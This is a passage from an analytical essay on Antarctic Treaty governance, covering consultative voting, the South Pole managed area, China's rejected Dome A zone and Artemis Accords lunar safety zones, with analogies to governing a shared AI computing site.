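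The birth had no effect on Argentina's claim, and states have an ordinary reason to inspect near their own stations, because they have transport there and know the ground. But a claimant may reasonably want people and equipment in place in case the treaty collapses, since its rivals might then pay little attention to the rule that their presence doesn't strengthen a claim.

This explanation works less well for a country such as China, which has no claim. Voting rights are a better explanation there, and the treaty links them to stations. The twelve original parties have permanent votes. Under Article IX(2) of the Antarctic Treaty, a state that joined later can vote only while it shows its interest in Antarctica by "conducting substantial research activity there, such as the establishment ...". China opened its first station in February 1985 and received its vote that October.

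The Antarctic Treaty lists a station only as an example of the substantial research that can earn a state a vote. The Netherlands got its vote in 1990 without a station, while Belarus has had one for years and still has no vote.

The vote is valuable because the meetings decide by consensus, so any single Consultative Party can block a proposal. At the Hiroshima meeting, an overwhelming majority wanted to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species. China and Russia blocked the proposal, the Odessa Journal reports.

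### The cost of entry and the complaint about a club

Substantial research in Antarctica is expensive. The US Congress approved $700 million for polar research and operations in 2026, including at least $118 million for Antarctic logistics. The $700 million covers Arctic work as well as the largest Antarctic programme, so it does not show the minimum a state would need to spend. But even a small programme needs ships or aircraft, fuel and trained crews, and someone eventually has to remove the buildings. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Australia makes flying inspections* describes these costs as a continuing concern for every operator.

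In 1982 Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, told the United Nations General Assembly that Antarctica belonged to the international community. Malaysia then led a campaign to replace the treaty with a regime open to all states. The campaign's supporters objected that a small group of states, mostly rich and including apartheid South Africa, was governing a continent on everyone's behalf without asking them. The treaty parties replied that any member of the United Nations could join and that votes should go to states that did real work there. Brazil, India and China gained votes between 1983 and 1985, which made it harder to describe the group as a rich countries' club. Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011 but has no vote. South Africa is still the only African state with one.

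The parties' reply is convincing for rules about fuel tanks, waste or aircraft, which have little effect unless the states running stations accept them. It is weaker for decisions such as whether to allow mining, which affect people in countries that will never send an expedition.

The parties also don't apply the research test consistently. Daily Maverick notes that a state with a vote has no legal obligation to keep doing much science, and that there is no agreement on how much would be enough. The twelve original parties clearly have no such obligation. For the others, the wording of Article IX(2) implies that a vote lapses when the research stops, but no state has ever lost its vote.

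The secrecy of the treaty meetings adds to the impression that the parties are a club. Press and McGee, who have both advised or represented Australia at the meetings, want the parties to consider admitting the media, which they currently exclude. The usual defence is that an audience would inhibit frank negotiation. However, *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026) reports that the Hiroshima minutes appeared within about a month, possibly a record, after Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea had pressed for more openness.

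### The applicants refused in Hiroshima

The Czech Republic was the last country to gain a vote, in 2014. Belarus has since applied, and its case seemed good. The Australian inspectors praised its station and its commitment to research. But at the 2024 meeting in Kochi, India, Ukraine and 17 other parties rejected the application, according to the Diplomatic Courier. The head of Ukraine's polar centre cited Belarus's support for Russia's invasion and its cooperation with scientific institutions in occupied Crimea.

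Canada applied too. According to Shibata (2024), the official record of the Kochi meeting lists objections to Belarus over politics and the quality of its science, and to Canada over having too few national activities in the electronic reporting system. Most of the voting states had not filed their own reports every year, which weakens the objection to Canada. Daily Maverick's *Japan repeats transparency fiction at global thermostat Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2026) attributes Canada's failure to Chinese and Russian vetoes.

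According to the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communique* (2025), the parties again failed to agree on either country in Milan. Türkiye joined the two applicants for the Hiroshima meeting of May 11 to 21, 2026, and the parties admitted none of the three. A fourth request, from Colombia, ran into procedural problems over its place on the agenda. In *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, Ferrada (2026) regards the outcome as more than a procedural setback.

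The host's communiqué says that the meeting considered each applicant on its own merit, which is hard to reconcile with other accounts. The Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg* reports that Türkiye seemed to come close to approval in private negotiations, while the rivalry between blocs held up Canada and Belarus. Ukraine's polar centre says that India wanted the parties to admit all the applicants or none. This account comes from one delegation, itself a party to the dispute, but if it is accurate, Türkiye was refused partly because of objections to other applicants.

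Giving a vote to states that do real work in Antarctica is defensible. But since 2024 the existing voters have decided applications largely on other grounds, and the consensus rule lets any one of them block an application on those grounds.

### If computing power carried a vote

Nobody appears to have proposed an equivalent of Article IX(2) for AI, but a similar arrangement could easily arise at a shared site, because the members that supply the most chips will expect the most say. If votes were proportional to computing power, the United States, with about three-quarters of the world's capacity, could outvote everyone else combined. The Antarctic rule is more equal, because each state that passes the test gets one vote, however large its programme.

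A threshold for computing power would be hard to set. The largest AI site grows about elevenfold in two years at the pace Epoch AI has measured since 2024, so a fixed threshold would soon admit states whose machines could not test the newest models. One that rose with the largest site would remove members that had kept all their machines running but could not afford to expand. Either version would also give governments a political reason to build more computing capacity. That is riskier than building unnecessary polar stations, which waste money and disturb some wildlife, because an unnecessary cluster can train another powerful model.

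It would be better to count safety work, such as completed tests and trained evaluators, even when a member did it on borrowed machines. The Netherlands qualified without owning a station, which suggests that this can work.

The invented data centre would still have a problem, because the national laboratory has closed one of the four halls. The laboratory's staff gain experience in that hall every week, while the other members' engineers cannot do the same work anywhere else. If votes depended on recent work, the other members would gradually lose their votes as well as their machine time. An Antarctic state kept out of one valley can do its research in another, but members of a shared computing site would need votes that do not lapse while a safety closure keeps them from working.

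## The South Pole: restricted research sectors that other states accepted

Most of the claimed sectors in Antarctica are wedges that narrow to a point at the South Pole. In the southern summer of 1956–57, the United States, which recognises none of the claims, built a station where the sectors meet, and it has run one there ever since. In 2007 the other voting states accepted restrictions on an area of about 26,344 square kilometres around the station, slightly larger than Sicily. Expeditions and low-flying aircraft have to go around most of it.

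The Amundsen-Scott South Pole Station stands on about 2,700 metres of ice, where the average temperature is −49.4°C. Snow crushed the first station. The present main building dates from 2008 and is raised on legs so that snow can blow past. About 150 people live there in summer and 45 in winter, when there are generally no flights for eight months. The United States Antarctic Program built every permanent structure at the Pole.

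### Managed areas and protected areas

The legal basis for the restrictions is Annex V of the environmental protocol. The annex came into force in May 2002 and offers two ways to regulate a place, which differ mainly in whether entry requires a permit. The text is in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Annex V to the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (2006).

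Nobody may enter an Antarctic Specially Protected Area without a written permit. Moe Island, a typical example in the South Orkneys, covers 1.2 square kilometres and has the largest unbroken moss banks of their kind in Antarctica. Under the plan in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Measures adopted at the Fortieth Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2018), a scientist needs a compelling purpose that no other place could serve, and must carry the permit on the island and report afterwards. Britain proposed the area but, like Ukraine at Collins Bay, cannot turn away a scientist whom another government has approved.

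An Antarctic Specially Managed Area is meant for places where different activities might interfere with each other. Entry "shall not require a permit", but the area's management plan can ban or limit particular activities in particular zones. Hughes (2026), in *The Antarctic Specially Managed Area (ASMA) spatial management tool*, notes that this causes some confusion about the plans' legal force. The Consultative Parties adopt the plans in the form they use for binding decisions, but no authority checks visitors as they enter, and each state is expected to make its own people comply.

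Any treaty party can propose a managed area by submitting a draft plan. An environmental committee reviews the plan, and the Consultative Parties must then adopt it by consensus. For 90 days after the meeting, any one of them can still hold up the plan by giving notice that it needs more time or cannot approve the plan. The designation lasts indefinitely unless the plan sets an end date. A review must begin at least every five years, but changing or revoking the plan also requires consensus.

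As a result, the United States cannot enlarge the South Pole area by itself, and the other states cannot abolish it without American consent. This is a weakness, because the state that benefits most can keep the restrictions in place after the reason for them has gone. The reviews have also been slow. The United States began one in 2012, and the Consultative Parties did not adopt the revised plan, which is still in force, until 2017.

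### The zones and the four sectors

The Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Management Plan for Antarctic Specially Managed Area No.5* (2017) divides the area into three kinds of zone. The Operations Zone, of about 4.3 square kilometres, contains the main station, a snow runway and a campsite for private visitors. Six Restricted Zones, which together cover less than two square kilometres, are open only to authorised people. They include the runway, the ground next to some instruments, and the buried first station, where the snow may hide cavities. Nearly everything else is the Scientific Zone, which has four sectors.

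| Sector | What it protects | What the plan bars | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air | Measurements of trace gases, airborne particles and snow chemistry | Flights below 2,000 metres, landings, overland transit and listed chemicals | Essential science, operations or management; upkeep of trails and markers |
| Quiet | Recordings of earthquakes | Motor vehicles, and equipment that vibrates above a set level | Work for the seismic observatory; trail upkeep; snow measurements; emergencies |
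| Downwind | Launches of balloons, some of which carry ozone instruments | Obstructions, and anything that needs upkeep such as snow clearing | Science and operations that leave the space clear |
| Dark | Telescopes and particle detectors | Experiments that emit light or radio noise above approved levels | Emissions within those levels; radio signals that aircraft need for safety |

The Clean Air Sector is a wedge 150 kilometres long that makes up about 97% of the managed area. An American observatory stands at its tip, about 450 metres from the main building. The wind blows from the wedge towards the station more than 90% of the time, so the air usually reaches the observatory before the station's generators. The instruments measure most of the gases to a few parts per trillion, and the plan bans more than 20 chemicals there, many of them refrigerants and solvents.

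The size of the wedge also has a physical basis. American research flights traced pollution plumes for hundreds of miles in stable air. The plan describes 150 kilometres as a reasonable buffer and notes that Arctic studies would justify twice that distance. A wedge twice as long would have covered four times the area, so the United States asked for less than the science might have supported.

The Quiet Sector surrounds a seismic observatory about 7.5 kilometres from the station, with instruments about 300 metres deep in the ice. These instruments can detect vibrations up to four times quieter than other observatories can. The plan sets the noise limit relative to a published curve based on the quietest conditions in the world. For vibrations faster than one per second, noise from equipment must stay 12 decibels below the curve.

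In the Dark Sector, the South Pole Telescope studies faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, and the IceCube detector uses more than 5,100 sensors in a cubic kilometre of ice to look for particles called neutrinos. Stray light and radio noise can interfere with this work. The plan gives no figure for the limit in this sector. The limit is whatever the national programme operating there approves, which in practice means the American programme.

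All these boundaries move, because the plan measures every sector from the station's buildings and the ice carries the station about ten metres a year. The area has shifted by nearly 200 metres since 2007. It protects the surroundings of a set of instruments without giving anyone a fixed piece of ground.

### Arriving from the Clean Air side

A private party skiing directly to the Pole from the coast south of Africa, along the 10° east meridian, would cross the Clean Air Sector, which lies roughly between 20° west and 110° east. The skiers don't need a permit to enter the managed area, but the plan forbids them to approach the Pole through this sector.

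Skiers have to go around the western edge of the restricted area. If they plan for this at the coast, the detour adds only about 20 kilometres to a journey of some 2,200. If they first learn of the rule when they reach the boundary, they have to ski nearly 80 kilometres along the boundary before turning towards the Pole. They should call the station at least 24 hours before arriving, and they may have to camp until the staff tell them it is safe to continue. A marked trail then leads to the campsite and the Pole.

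A private aircraft on the same route could cross the sector above 2,000 metres but would have to descend outside it. It would also need advance approval from the American programme to use the ski-way.

If the skiers ignored the rule, the station's staff could record the breach and refuse them a tour, but not fine them. That would be up to the skiers' own government, which would have to tell the other parties what it had done. United States and Norway's *Amundsen-Scott South Pole Station, South Pole Antarctica Specially Managed Area* (2016) mentions some relatively minor incursions into the Clean Air Sector, which the operator was addressing with better signs and markers.

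The rule has made work harder for other scientists. Scientific American's *Running into an invisible wall*, a dispatch from a survey camp, describes an aircraft that had to fly around the wedge-shaped sector, which lengthened a seven-hour mission to ten hours. British colleagues were seeking permission to fly through it, and the writer wondered whether it would come before the survey ended. According to Hughes, British researchers on PolarGAP, a survey with European Space Agency funding, reached a compromise with the United States on flights in the sector.

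### Whether the operator follows the same rules

Most of the restrictions apply to American staff too. They may enter the Clean Air and Quiet Sectors only for essential reasons, and the operator must record their trips. Vehicles must stop 50 metres short of the atmospheric observatory, and anyone who goes onto its roof must log the visit. The United States Antarctic Program's *FY16 Air Operation Manual* lists the Clean Air Sector as a "No Fly Zone" in an attachment, which suggests that the ban applies to the programme's own pilots. The programme also moved its ski-way after 2007 so that it no longer overlapped the sector.

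However, the new ski-way slightly overlapped a protected circle around the seismic observatory. The station was also dumping snow that had piled up behind its buildings in that circle and in the Dark Sector. The United States and Norway described these dumping sites as among the few practical options and were considering a smaller circle to suit the station's needs. The 2017 plan put the ski-way in the Operations Zone and drew the edge of the Quiet Sector along that zone's boundary. The plan therefore seems to have ended the overlap by moving the protected area's boundary instead of the runway.

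Some of the rules openly favour the operator. Private expeditions must carry out all their waste, including human waste, while the station may put its sewage into the ice. The exceptions for "operational" purposes also mainly benefit the only state with permanent operations there.

There is a good physical reason to treat the station's diesel generators differently from other people's aircraft, although this looks like the most obvious double standard. The generators run a few hundred metres from instruments that the aircraft must avoid by 150 kilometres, but the wind usually carries the generators' exhaust away from the observatory. An aircraft in the wedge would be upwind of it.

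The rules bind the operator fairly well, though not equally, partly because American scientists rely on the clean air and the quiet and would be among the first to complain if American vehicles spoiled their data. That protection is weaker where the station's logistics compete with research, as the ski-way and the snow dumping show. Other states can also check compliance through inspections, as Australia did in December 2016.

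### Does American leadership amount to appropriation?

The first argument for calling this appropriation is that the United States alone sponsored the original proposal for the rules. According to the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Management Plan for Antarctic Specially Managed Area No 5* (2007), it also "volunteered to take the lead" in coordinating activities, though the United States Antarctic Program explains that a managed area's sponsor customarily does so. The group that oversees the plan first met in August 2015, eight years after the area's creation. The 25 participants came from the American science agency that funds the station, the company that runs it under contract, and the Norwegian Polar Institute. Britain has since joined, but the United States Antarctic Program lists an American official as the chair.

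The United States has also gained a lasting priority of use in the sector, even though it has no title to the ice. Clean air measurements require an empty wedge, but the observatory at its tip need not be American. The American projects came first, however, and under the plan, new activities in the sector should not interfere with projects "already established". Another state could hardly build a station in the wedge without ruining a record that goes back decades.

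The United States needed the consent of the other Consultative Parties for the restrictions at the South Pole. Any of them, including the states whose claims meet there, could have blocked the plan in 2007 and again in 2017. Two of the claimants, Britain and Norway, now help manage the area, and other states can ask to join them. Article IV made consent easier because it ensured that letting the United States coordinate flights could not affect any territorial claim.

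The charge of appropriation is therefore mostly wrong about the land but partly right about priority in using it. Other states could accept that priority easily because they gave up empty ice that few of them wanted to use. They can also run their own experiments at the Pole if they coordinate with the American programme. In the hypothetical data centre, by contrast, the excluded members gave up machines they had paid for and had no vote on the closure.

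The sectors also differ in how easily an outsider can check the reasons for their restrictions. Anyone with a seismometer can compare a machine's vibrations with the published limit in the Quiet Sector, but in the Dark Sector an outsider has to ask the operator what level it will approve. A laboratory that closes a hall because a model is "dangerous" is closer to the Dark Sector, and its partners would have more reason to trust it if it published the threshold and let them check it.

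### Six managed areas, and none since 2008

The South Pole is one of six managed areas now in force and makes up more than half of their total area. Hughes counts 76 protected areas, which are usually far smaller. The Consultative Parties approved seven managed areas between 2004 and 2008, replaced one of them with a larger protected area in 2014, and have created none since. Six later initiatives, including a Chinese proposal for similar sectors at Dome A, have produced nothing so far. The parties established two new protected areas at the Hiroshima meeting in May 2026, but Japan's Foreign Ministry reported no new managed area.

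Nobody has systematically reviewed how well the six areas work. Hughes's examples of success include a shared volcano-monitoring network and an evacuation plan on Deception Island, and the compromise over the British flights. Two other cases suggest weaknesses. The plan for Admiralty Bay had not mentioned fishing, and in the 2009–10 season vessels caught 11,500 tonnes of krill in the managed area, where scientists were studying krill and the animals that eat it. In the Larsemann Hills, India announced a new station outside the zone set aside for buildings just before the parties were due to approve the plan, and they redrew the plan to fit the station.

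Only three inspections of managed areas have taken place, so most of the evidence comes from the states that run the areas. Hughes works for the British Antarctic Survey and is Britain's contact for the South Pole group, so he knows the system from the inside but is also part of it. Readers can easily check his count of areas against public records, but his explanation for the lack of new ones relies more on judgement.

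He thinks politics is the main obstacle. A state that controls a runway or port that others depend on may not want to share its influence with a management group. When a state proposes a managed area where it alone operates, others may suspect that it wants to make its dominance official.

The American proposal for the South Pole fitted that second description, yet it succeeded. This was probably partly because there were already conflicts to manage, as scientists from many countries worked at the Pole and about 190 private visitors were arriving each season by the late 2000s. It may also have helped that the parties were approving several other managed areas in those years. A single case cannot show which mattered more. Hughes concludes that a new proposal is more likely to succeed if several states sponsor it and it has little effect on the influence of those already there. The American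 plan had only one sponsor, but it left the United States in charge of the station, the runway and most of the coordination.

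## Dome A: a protected zone that other states refused

In May 2013, at a treaty meeting in Belgium, China asked the other Consultative Parties to create a managed area around its Kunlun station at Dome A, the highest point of the Antarctic ice sheet. They had accepted an American plan for such an area at the South Pole six years earlier. No other state supported the Chinese plan that year or in the next three years.

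### A station the size of a tennis court

Dome A rises to 4,093 metres in the interior of East Antarctica, and astronomers want to work there because of the air. At most observatories, turbulence blurs starlight, water vapour absorbs much of the infrared light, and the warm air emits infrared light of its own. The air at Dome A is thin, extremely dry and cold, and it is often stable because the coldest layer lies at the bottom and does not rise. The University of New South Wales page *Dome A, Antarctica* reports that more than a decade of testing found sites on the high plateau far better than existing mid-latitude observatories.

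Kunlun's main telescope has an aperture of only half a metre, but each image covers about twenty times the area of the full Moon. Astronomers have used it to look for exploding stars and for planets passing in front of their stars. China also hoped to drill ice cores more than a million years old at the site.

A Chinese expedition first reached the summit of Dome A in the 2004–05 season. In 2007, China announced its plan for a station there, followed by a draft environmental study, the Chinese Arctic and Antarctic Administration's *Proposed Construction and Operation of the new Chinese Dome A Station* (2008). Crews finished the building in January 2009. *“Logrolling” in Antarctic governance* (McGee, Arpi and Jackson, 2020) gives its floor area as 240 square metres, with room for up to 28 people.

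Kunlun stands in the sector that Australia claims. Australia did not object to it, and an Australian emergency team later helped save the life of a Chinese expedition doctor with severe altitude sickness. The station opens only in summer, and according to The Strategist, a website on Australian defence policy, China does not use it every season.

### The plan and the code of conduct

The draft plan covered about 19,000 square kilometres at Dome A, nearly three-quarters the size of the managed area at the South Pole. It proposed sectors like those at the Pole. China argued that planning in advance would better protect the area's scientific and environmental value, and that an agreed plan would help Kunlun become a platform for international cooperation. *Legal implications of Chinese Kunlun Station at Dome A* (Hataya and Shibata, 2019) notes that the draft also aimed to protect the area's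 logistical value, which mattered mainly to China, the only state with logistics there. As in any managed area, other countries' expeditions could have entered without a permit but would have had to keep to the plan's limits.

China submitted the plan again in 2014, 2015 and 2016. By 2017 it had put forward a code of conduct for exploration and research at Dome A instead. Australia's foreign ministry answered that such a code had "no formal standing" and could not bind other states. The international lawyer Donald Rothwell said that a code that applied to anyone other than Chinese personnel would look like an assertion of sovereignty.

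Some codes of conduct have applied beyond the staff of the programme that wrote them, although McGee and colleagues say that earlier codes did not. The UK government's text of the measures adopted in 2007 includes an environmental code of conduct attached to the plan for the Larsemann Hills, where several countries work. The Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting (2019) endorsed a code on the use of animals in research at the same Prague meeting where China's code failed to gain consensus. The parties had agreed to both of those codes. A code for Dome A could have covered every visitor in the same way, but only with the other parties' consent.

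The other treaty parties have never agreed to a managed area at Dome A, and as of 2026 there is no agreed code of conduct for it either. Press, a former director of Australia's Antarctic agency, wrote in 2019 that no proposal for a managed area was then before the parties, and that several of them thought the code could help China manage its own activities. Chen reported in *Are China and the US jostling for position at the highest point* that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, Beijing was still leading "open negotiations" on a managed area. Meanwhile, the Chinese government submitted a draft law on Antarctic activities and environmental protection to the national legislature in December 2025, according to The Star's *China drafts Antarctica activities and environment law to protect national interests* (2025).

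### Rules for people who were not there

Eight states commented on the plan between meetings: Argentina, Australia, France, Germany, New Zealand, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their main objection was that Dome A had no conflicting activities to coordinate. Press points out that China ran the only research programme there and that no tourist operators visited.

Press also relies on the wording of Annex V, which says that managed areas may include places where activities pose "risks of mutual interference or cumulative environmental impacts". But "may include" introduces examples rather than requirements. The preceding paragraph allows a managed area where activities "may in the future be conducted", and it lists reducing environmental damage as a sufficient purpose. A single operator can cause such damage. China's proposal was therefore probably within the rules. However,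 the same paragraph says only that the parties "may" designate such an area, so they were also free to decide that this one was unnecessary.

The objection about environmental need was stronger. Australia, France and others said China's national procedures were a good basis for managing its own people, and that the draft plan could guide them. The United States also recommended national management and thought it was the wrong time to create a managed area. Nearly all the potential pollution at Dome A in 2013 came from Chinese vehicles and generators. China could restrict these without anyone's consent, so an international zone would have added only rules for other countries.

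Several states were also uneasy about giving a managed area to the only operator present. China would have written the first draft of rules that later arrivals had to follow. If the plan had protected established projects, as the South Pole's does, a second country's telescope would have had to fit around the Chinese ones. Once the parties had adopted the plan, they could not have revoked it without China's agreement.

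Korybko (2019), in *China-proposed code of conduct for Antarctica deserves fair hearing*, an opinion article for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, argues that agreeing on rules early would make each country's behaviour more predictable before several of them ran similar experiments in the same place. This is reasonable, because states accept a boundary more easily before they have built where it forbids building, as India's late announcement of a station in the Larsemann Hills showed. But early rules also favour whoever is already there, since future users have no experience of the place and may not yet know that they will want to go. China could have reduced that advantage by finding a co-sponsor with its own plans for the dome.

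### An attempt at control

Anne-Marie Brady, a New Zealand specialist on Chinese polar policy, argues that China regards protected areas as a form of sovereignty. A Lowy Institute article attributes to China the view that managed areas are "a form of soft presence" for states that want to control territory. If China holds that view, it could have wanted a zone to gain control, or to avoid being left out because it thought its rivals already had such control elsewhere.

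McGee and colleagues consider the theory of "soft sovereignty" improbable because, under Article IV, a zone could help a claim only if the treaty collapsed. They are right about legal title, but their argument does not cover control without title. The United States gained lasting priority of use at the South Pole without claiming territory there, and China could have gained the same at Dome A, which would have been valuable even if China never wanted to own the area.

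There is little direct evidence of a larger territorial plan. China Matters' *China's Antarctic ambitions* describes Antarctica as a peripheral interest for Beijing, which published a policy paper on the Arctic in 2018 but had none for the Antarctic. A station that is empty in some summers also provides little control over the area. A formal zone would have mattered more for that reason, because its restrictions would have applied even when nobody was there.

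Chen describes a temporary American base about 100 kilometres from Kunlun, which some Chinese researchers saw as an attempt to block the managed area. But Press and McGee and colleagues describe China as the only operator at Dome A. Setting up a base would have been an odd way to obstruct the plan, because a second operator would have created the need for coordination that the other states had found missing.

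### A double standard against a newcomer

China's proposal closely followed the managed areas that older Antarctic powers had already set up. At the South Pole, as at Dome A, a single state had built all the permanent structures and sponsored the plan alone. Wang Wanlu (2023), a researcher at Nanjing University, describes an "Antarctic monopoly group" that seeks advantages for its members' sovereignty and concentrates power over the continent among them. In this view, the early arrivals set up managed areas for themselves, then raised the standard when China wanted one.

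The list of states that commented gives this some support. Dynamic's *Antarctic Ambitions* names New Zealand, the United Kingdom, France and Norway as the only countries that recognise Australia's claim. Those four and Australia were all among the eight. Korybko goes further and suggests that Australia acted out of spite, or out of jealousy that China had built a station on the dome and Australia had not.

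Press, who had worked on Antarctic matters for two decades, replies that Australian officials did not think about Dome A in terms of sovereignty. He was not a neutral witness, since he advised the Australian delegation at the Prague meeting, as *Eyes wide open* (Bergin and Press, 2020) discloses. But Australia's conduct supports him, because it had accepted Kunlun itself, a much more visible presence on ground it claims than a set of rules would have been. McGee and colleagues add that an objection based on the claim would have been pointless under Article IV and would have invited other states to use the same argument against Australia. The claim may have influenced some officials privately, but it cannot explain why the United States and Germany also had doubts, since neither recognises it.

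The parties have accepted other Chinese proposals in the Australian sector. China joined Australia, India, Romania and Russia in proposing the managed area in the Larsemann Hills. It proposed a specially protected area at Amanda Bay with Australia, and another at Mount Harding on its own. Both have stricter rules than the zone at Dome A would have had. In Prague, a plan by China, Italy and South Korea for a protected area at Inexpressible Island went forward for review, while the code for Dome A stalled.

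China asked for a managed area, which comparable stations did not have. Hataya and Shibata compare Kunlun with Japan's Dome Fuji station, which opened in 1995 at 3,810 metres and has a similar climate. Japan has drilled deep ice cores there and plans an infrared observatory nearby. Neither Dome Fuji nor Dome C, where France and Italy run a station, has a managed area. The South Pole is the only inland site on the plateau with one.

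### Dome A and the South Pole compared

| | South Pole | Dome A |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The American programme, scientists from many other countries, and about 190 private visitors a season by the late 2000s | The Chinese programme, in some summers |
| Evidence of interference | Pollution plumes that research aircraft had traced; instruments sensitive to traffic, light and radio noise | Similar risks to instruments, but no other users to cause them |
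| Size | About 26,344 square kilometres | About 19,000 square kilometres |
| Timing | Adopted in 2007, fifty years after the first station and while the parties were approving several managed areas | First proposed in 2013, four years after the station opened and five years after the last approval of a managed area |
| Lead state | United States, as sole sponsor | China, as sole sponsor |

The number of users best explains the different outcomes, and it is the reason the objecting states gave at the time. Size cannot explain them, because the accepted area was the larger one, and neither can having a single sponsor. An American plan for a dome that only Americans visited would have been a fair test of whether the objecting states meant what they said, but the United States never proposed one.

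Every initiative for a new managed area since 2008 has failed, so the parties may have refused China's plan out of a general reluctance that had little to do with China. China would still have a grievance, because refusing all new managed areas favours the states that already lead one. The refusal was justified on the facts of 2013, but it would be much harder to justify if another country opened a station on the dome and the parties turned down the same plan again.

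### What consensus stopped

Article IV would have kept China from gaining title to Dome A even if the parties had accepted the plan. But it would not have protected foreign astronomers from rules about where they could set up telescopes. Other states avoided such rules because the plan needed their consent.

The other states kept the right to work at Dome A on equal terms, but their refusal did not bring any of them there. China still has the only station on the summit and can in practice use the site as if it were reserved. The other parties also cannot veto stations, including the summer station that China plans at Cox Point in Marie Byrd Land. The Australian Antarctic Program has invited public comment on that plan. The consensus rule therefore lets states block formal exclusion, but it does not prevent exclusion when only one state is able to reach a site.

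### If a majority had decided

If the parties had put the managed area to a simple majority vote in 2016, China would have needed 15 of the 29 Consultative Parties' votes. If the eight states that had commented all voted against, China would have needed its own vote and 14 of the other 20. According to Press, the plan never received any formal support, so China would probably have lost.

The result is less certain than that record suggests, because when one objection is enough to block a proposal, other delegations need not reveal their preferences. McGee and colleagues note that some states stay silent and let another take the blame for objecting, while others do not care about the outcome. A government with no interest in an empty plateau might have traded its vote for little in return. McGee and colleagues examine one such trade, in which Australia would support special arrangements at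 Dome A and China would drop its opposition to marine reserves off East Antarctica. They warn that it could damage the treaty system by making its rules subject to trade, and that two states could not deliver everyone else's consent. Under majority voting, China could have ignored the firmest opponents and bargained with the rest.

The plan would therefore probably have failed even without the consensus rule, but the rule made its failure certain because a single firm objector could block the zone without finding fourteen allies. Under majority voting, a state with more allies could impose a similar zone on those that had voted against it, and Article IV would guarantee only that they had not lost any territory.

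The veto has a serious drawback, because China has also used it to block protections that other states wanted. Daily Maverick's *Endurance test* (2024) reports that China and Argentina opposed further protection for the wreck of Ernest Shackleton's ship at the 2024 meeting. In the separate commission that regulates fishing around Antarctica, China and Russia blocked new marine reserves for six consecutive years although most members wanted them, according to Scientific American's *China and Russia Continue to Block Protections for Antarctica*. Press regards this as quite different from the refusal at Dome A, because one or two states were frustrating nearly everyone else, whereas China had been alone in wanting its zone. He has a point about legitimacy, but the same rule allowed both outcomes. Majority voting would have created the reserves, including those that really protect wildlife. It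 would also have removed the guarantee against a zone that mainly serves its sponsor.

The owners of a shared data centre would face a similar choice. If the five states in the invented case had required unanimous consent to close a hall, the national laboratory could not have closed it alone. But if reopening the hall also required unanimous consent, the laboratory's own government could keep it closed indefinitely. A state can use its veto to prevent an indefinite closure, as China did with the Ross Sea marine reserve, which covers 1.55 million square kilometres. China agreed to the reserve in 2016 only after its sponsors had cut the original area by 40%, added a zone for krill research and accepted that the reserve would expire after 35 years.

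## Safety zones on the Moon and the charge of appropriation

At Dome A, China needed the consent of every other voting state to create a protected zone. The Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for civil space activity, let states that follow them announce safety zones around their own equipment or operations on the Moon without a vote. Within a safety zone, the operator asks or requires others to coordinate or keep away. Critics say such zones would let the first arrivals take over the few good sites near the lunar south pole.

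Space lawyers have argued more directly than Antarctic lawyers about when exclusion becomes ownership, because a lunar base that amounts to appropriation breaches a treaty. A station in Antarctica cannot affect title, so nobody has to determine whether forty years of occupation amount to a claim.

### A ban instead of a freeze

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans national appropriation of the Moon "by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation ...". Article I gives all states free access to every area of the Moon. A state that puts a lander there still owns the lander, but not the ground under it.

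Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to act with "due regard" to one another's interests. A state that expects its plans to interfere harmfully with another's activities must consult first, and a state that fears such interference can ask for consultations. The treaty does not define harmful interference, and the consultations need not end in agreement. Article XII opens stations on the Moon to representatives of other parties on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable notice, whereas Antarctic inspectors need not give notice.

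The Outer Space Treaty's ban on appropriation is stricter than the Antarctic freeze. It allows objectors to argue that exclusive occupation is itself unlawful, even if the occupier never asserts title, whereas Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty does not. But no authority has the job of deciding where use stops and appropriation starts. *A crater of our own making* (Agrawal, 2026) argues that the existing law suits exploration and that a busier Moon will need a regime for managing it. The Moon Agreement of 1979 called for an international regime to govern mining, but only 18 states had ratified it by 2023.

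### What the Artemis Accords require

The United States and seven other countries signed the Accords in October 2020. *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (Shaw, 2026) counts 77 signatories as of October 19, 2026. China and Russia are not among them. NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020) describes itself as a political commitment, so it creates no new legal duties. It covers the work of civil space agencies, and of companies only when they act on a signatory's behalf.

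A signatory that sets up, changes or ends a safety zone should promptly notify the other signatories and the UN Secretary-General. If another signatory asks, it must explain the basis for the zone, subject to its national rules on disclosure. The other signatories commit to notify the zone's operator and coordinate with it before they operate inside the zone.

The zone should cover the area where normal operations or an accident "could reasonably cause harmful interference". The operator should base its size on accepted scientific and engineering principles, but there is no maximum size. Zones are temporary and end "when the relevant operation ceases". The signatories promise to respect free access to all areas of the Moon.

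These terms cover fairly well what harm a zone prevents and how narrow it should be. They are weaker on who decides and who checks, because the operator draws the boundary and determines when its operation is over. Signatories need to respect only "reasonable" zones, but if two disagree about what is reasonable, the Accords provide only for further consultation.

### The case that a zone takes the land

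The charge of appropriation depends on scarcity. Some places near the south pole get long periods of sunlight and are close to ground that may hold ice, and many missions are heading for them. Mehta (2026), in *Can we avoid land-grabs on the Moon through physics and geology*, reports that China's Chang'e 7 lander, due to launch in 2027, and an Indian-Japanese rover are aiming for about 89° south. Several American and European missions are targeting sites within a few degrees. A degree of latitude on the Moon is about 30 kilometres, so any two sites at 89° south are at most about 60 kilometres apart.

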